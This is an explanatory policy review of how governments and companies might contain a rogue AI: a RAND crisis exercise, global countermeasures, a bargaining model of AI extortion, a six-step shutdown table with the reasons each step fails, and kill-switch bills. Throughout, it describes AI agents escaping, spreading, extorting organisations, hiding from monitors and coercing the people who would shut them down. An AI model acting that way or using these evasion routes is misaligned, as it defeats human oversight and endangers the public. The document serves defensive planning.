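*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Players took the roles of the US president's senior national security advisers and had two hours to recommend a response to a crisis. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, including every place in the fourth, and analysts filled the other 33. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts.

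In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents. The agents were spreading through computers worldwide and had begun to take over factories, for no known reason.

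The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so the players wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

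In every run, players wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but doubted the government could do it. They did not know which systems to disconnect first, and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and ran the machines. They also could not say how much harm their emergency measures would do to the public.

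Players in all four runs wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care. Players in one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the networks they would use to organise a response, so they would need a separate, secure way to communicate. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

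The AI in the scenario never communicated, so the players had to guess what it wanted. They asked for a better understanding of a rogue AI's motives and of how to talk to one. Because the AI made no demands, it had no leverage, however many people it killed, and the exercise tested the players' ability to stop an attack rather than to resist coercion. A demand would have given them some evidence of who was attacking and why, but they would also have argued over whether to meet it.

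An exercise like this is good at revealing what officials don't know and what tools they lack, but it can't show whether those tools would work. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI, but that was largely because the AI in the scenario had already spread across the world's computers. Two hours of role-play is also a poor guide to what a real government would do with its full staff and intelligence services. RAND may let players in later runs identify the attacker quickly, which would better test how much that ability helps.

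### Three global countermeasures

Michael Vermeer, who helped write the report on the exercise, considered the worst case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). The paper assumes an AI that threatens catastrophe and has spread around the world, or soon will. It examines three measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice.

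The first is an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon detonated in space, which can damage electronics and power grids on the ground. The extent of the damage is very uncertain because buildings and built-in protection shield many devices. The large data centres an AI might use could be among the better shielded. The pulse might therefore cripple the electricity and communications people needed to fight the AI while leaving much of the AI's hardware intact. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonation for the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using a pulse would be met.

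Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard. The internet has no central switch, and when one route fails, traffic can take another. The United States would need many organisations to act together, including foreign ones it does not control. Without preparation, a shutdown would do massive economic harm, because banking, traffic control, public safety and other services rely on the internet. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, and organise that work without the internet.

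The remaining option is to release other AI systems that might compete with the rogue one for computing power, or find and delete it. Vermeer considers this more likely to work than the other two options, but it is still speculative. A counter-AI might need as much freedom as its opponent to win, and people could then lose control of it too. Its main advantage would be computing power, since defenders could give it entire data centres while the rogue AI would have only what it could steal.

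Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable in the most extreme case, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. The paper deliberately leaves out smaller measures and any attempt to deter, coerce or persuade the AI.

### When refusing does its own damage

The earlier comparison between refusing and complying assumed that a target that refused would simply repair its systems. If it also had to disconnect services that were still working, refusing would cost more. Adding that cost, C, to the earlier formula gives

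S = L(R) + C − L(a)

As before, L(R) is the loss if the target makes its own repairs, and L(a) is the loss if it complies and the attacker cooperates.

In the example of an outage that costs $100 million a day, a target that could restore service in 4 days had no reason to pay. If getting the AI out also means disconnecting other services for those 4 days, at an extra $150 million a day, then C is $600 million and S rises from $200 million to $800 million. With an even chance that the AI keeps its word and $150 million of harm from showing that extortion works, the target would pay up to $250 million. The AI would gain this leverage without doing any more damage itself. Similarly, the fuel shortage in the Colonial Pipeline case came from the company's own precautionary shutdown.

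C adds to the AI's leverage only if complying would avoid the disconnection. A government that planned to disconnect everything anyway, to make sure the AI was gone, would incur C whether or not it complied. C should therefore add the most leverage when the AI demands to be left running, because complying then means not searching for it. But D, the harm from meeting the demand, would also be larger, since people would have to live with an AI they could not trust.

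A planned disconnection may also do less harm than an attack on the same services. Officials could warn hospitals, choose the time and reconnect the most urgent services first. People could improvise for a while, as they have in real outages.

If the government used an electromagnetic pulse to shut the AI out, C might be larger than the harm the AI was threatening. Refusing that way would make sense only if the demand itself was catastrophic, such as a permanent surrender of human control.

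### Could officials just pull the plug?

Cutting off a single data centre would be far cheaper. If the disconnection in the example cost only $10 million a day, C would be $40 million and S $240 million. The expected saving from complying would be $120 million, which is less than the harm from rewarding extortion, so the target would again pay nothing. Vermeer accepts that measures such as cutting a data centre's power would probably be better than a pulse where officials can identify specific targets.

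But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI. The paper puts cutting the power last of six steps because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
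| Cut its network access and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has access that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| Order others to cut its network connections | Internet and hosting companies | Many companies must act, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
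| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI is using computers abroad |

The early steps can be quick when the developer cooperates, as Anthropic did over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Developers have also been improving their own emergency procedures. OpenAI staff who receive an alert about an agent must now pause the agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). But these procedures work only if somebody notices the problem. In an Anthropic test, monitors missed half of 40 simulated attacks designed to evade them.

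Finding the right building may be difficult too. Running an AI takes far less computing power than training it, so an escaped system could be in one of many small sites that few people know about. If the government cut off grid power to the site, backup power would keep the system running for longer. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent cases in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection.

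They argue that a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that officials can identify. In a national emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Cutting the power probably would not stop an AI that could move to new computers before anyone issued an order.

Colgan and colleagues' illustration is closer to extortion than RAND's exercise is. A mid-sized company's AI agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments from them as "consulting fees". The company's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. Colgan and colleagues add that an AI might also persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. Threatening a data centre's manager might work where threatening the government would fail, since the manager might be harmed personally, while the consequences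 of giving in might fall mostly on others.

### Making a shutdown easier to bear

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidents from deliberate attempts by an AI to escape control. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those in financial markets, for accidents such as AI agents interacting too fast for people to follow. If an AI were resisting control, officials would escalate in stages and keep each measure in place until they had checked that it had worked. The last stage would be a widespread shutdown of power and production. This could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for an imminent loss of human control.

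People would have to remove the AI before reconnecting services, because it might start up again if they had only stopped it. Searching for it could keep services disconnected for much longer than the initial emergency.

Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing society to cope with the shutdown itself by making supplies of food, medicine and electricity more resilient. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they expected the harm to be manageable. In bargaining terms, these preparations reduce C, and sometimes also the damage the AI could do directly.

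Gruetzemacher also expects resilience to deter an AI by making it less certain that a takeover would succeed. This argument is less convincing because an AI that expects to be replaced soon may take large risks anyway, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges. The preparations would still be useful if deterrence failed, and most would also help in a storm or an ordinary blackout.

Businesses would also need to prepare, since a shutdown could take away AI tools they use every day. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that this could disrupt work worldwide and that organisations need a plan for it.

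### What governments have planned since mid-2026

On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let homeland security officials order AI companies to shut down dangerous models. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, links the bill to the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, but the published draft is dated 13 July, before the disclosure.

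The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop an AI system and cut off its users if the system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earns them at least $500 million a year. The government could order them to act after an incident, and a company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. An appeal to the department would not suspend the order.

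The bill would require officials writing the rules to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to make companies move essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. This is the bill's most useful provision against a hostage-taker, because it could make refusing the demands less disruptive.

The bill's definition of an incident includes an AI pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend, so officials could act on a threat before the AI had done any damage. But the definition excludes structured testing, so it is unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The bill would also do little about the agent in Colgan and colleagues' illustration, because the mid-sized company running it would probably earn too little to qualify and the original developer would have no control over it.

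In November, California and members of Congress proposed further emergency measures. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that none had become law by 23 November and criticises them for leaving unclear what evidence would justify a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues argue that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would do it.

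British MPs proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down data centres and AI systems in an emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers and called them a "vital safety net", according to IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Such powers would not reach an AI running on computers abroad.

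China began planning earlier, and its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that China could build on the emergency system it has developed since the early 2000s. Listing AI security gives officials an established organisation to work through, but it does not show that they could contain the danger.

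The United States has no equivalent federal plan for a dangerous AI system, according to The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy. California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but reporting an incident does not give officials a way to stop it. The companies may have done more planning. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, an article in Tom's Hardware, describes Anthropic, OpenAI and others preparing contingency plans and rehearsing for a runaway AI.
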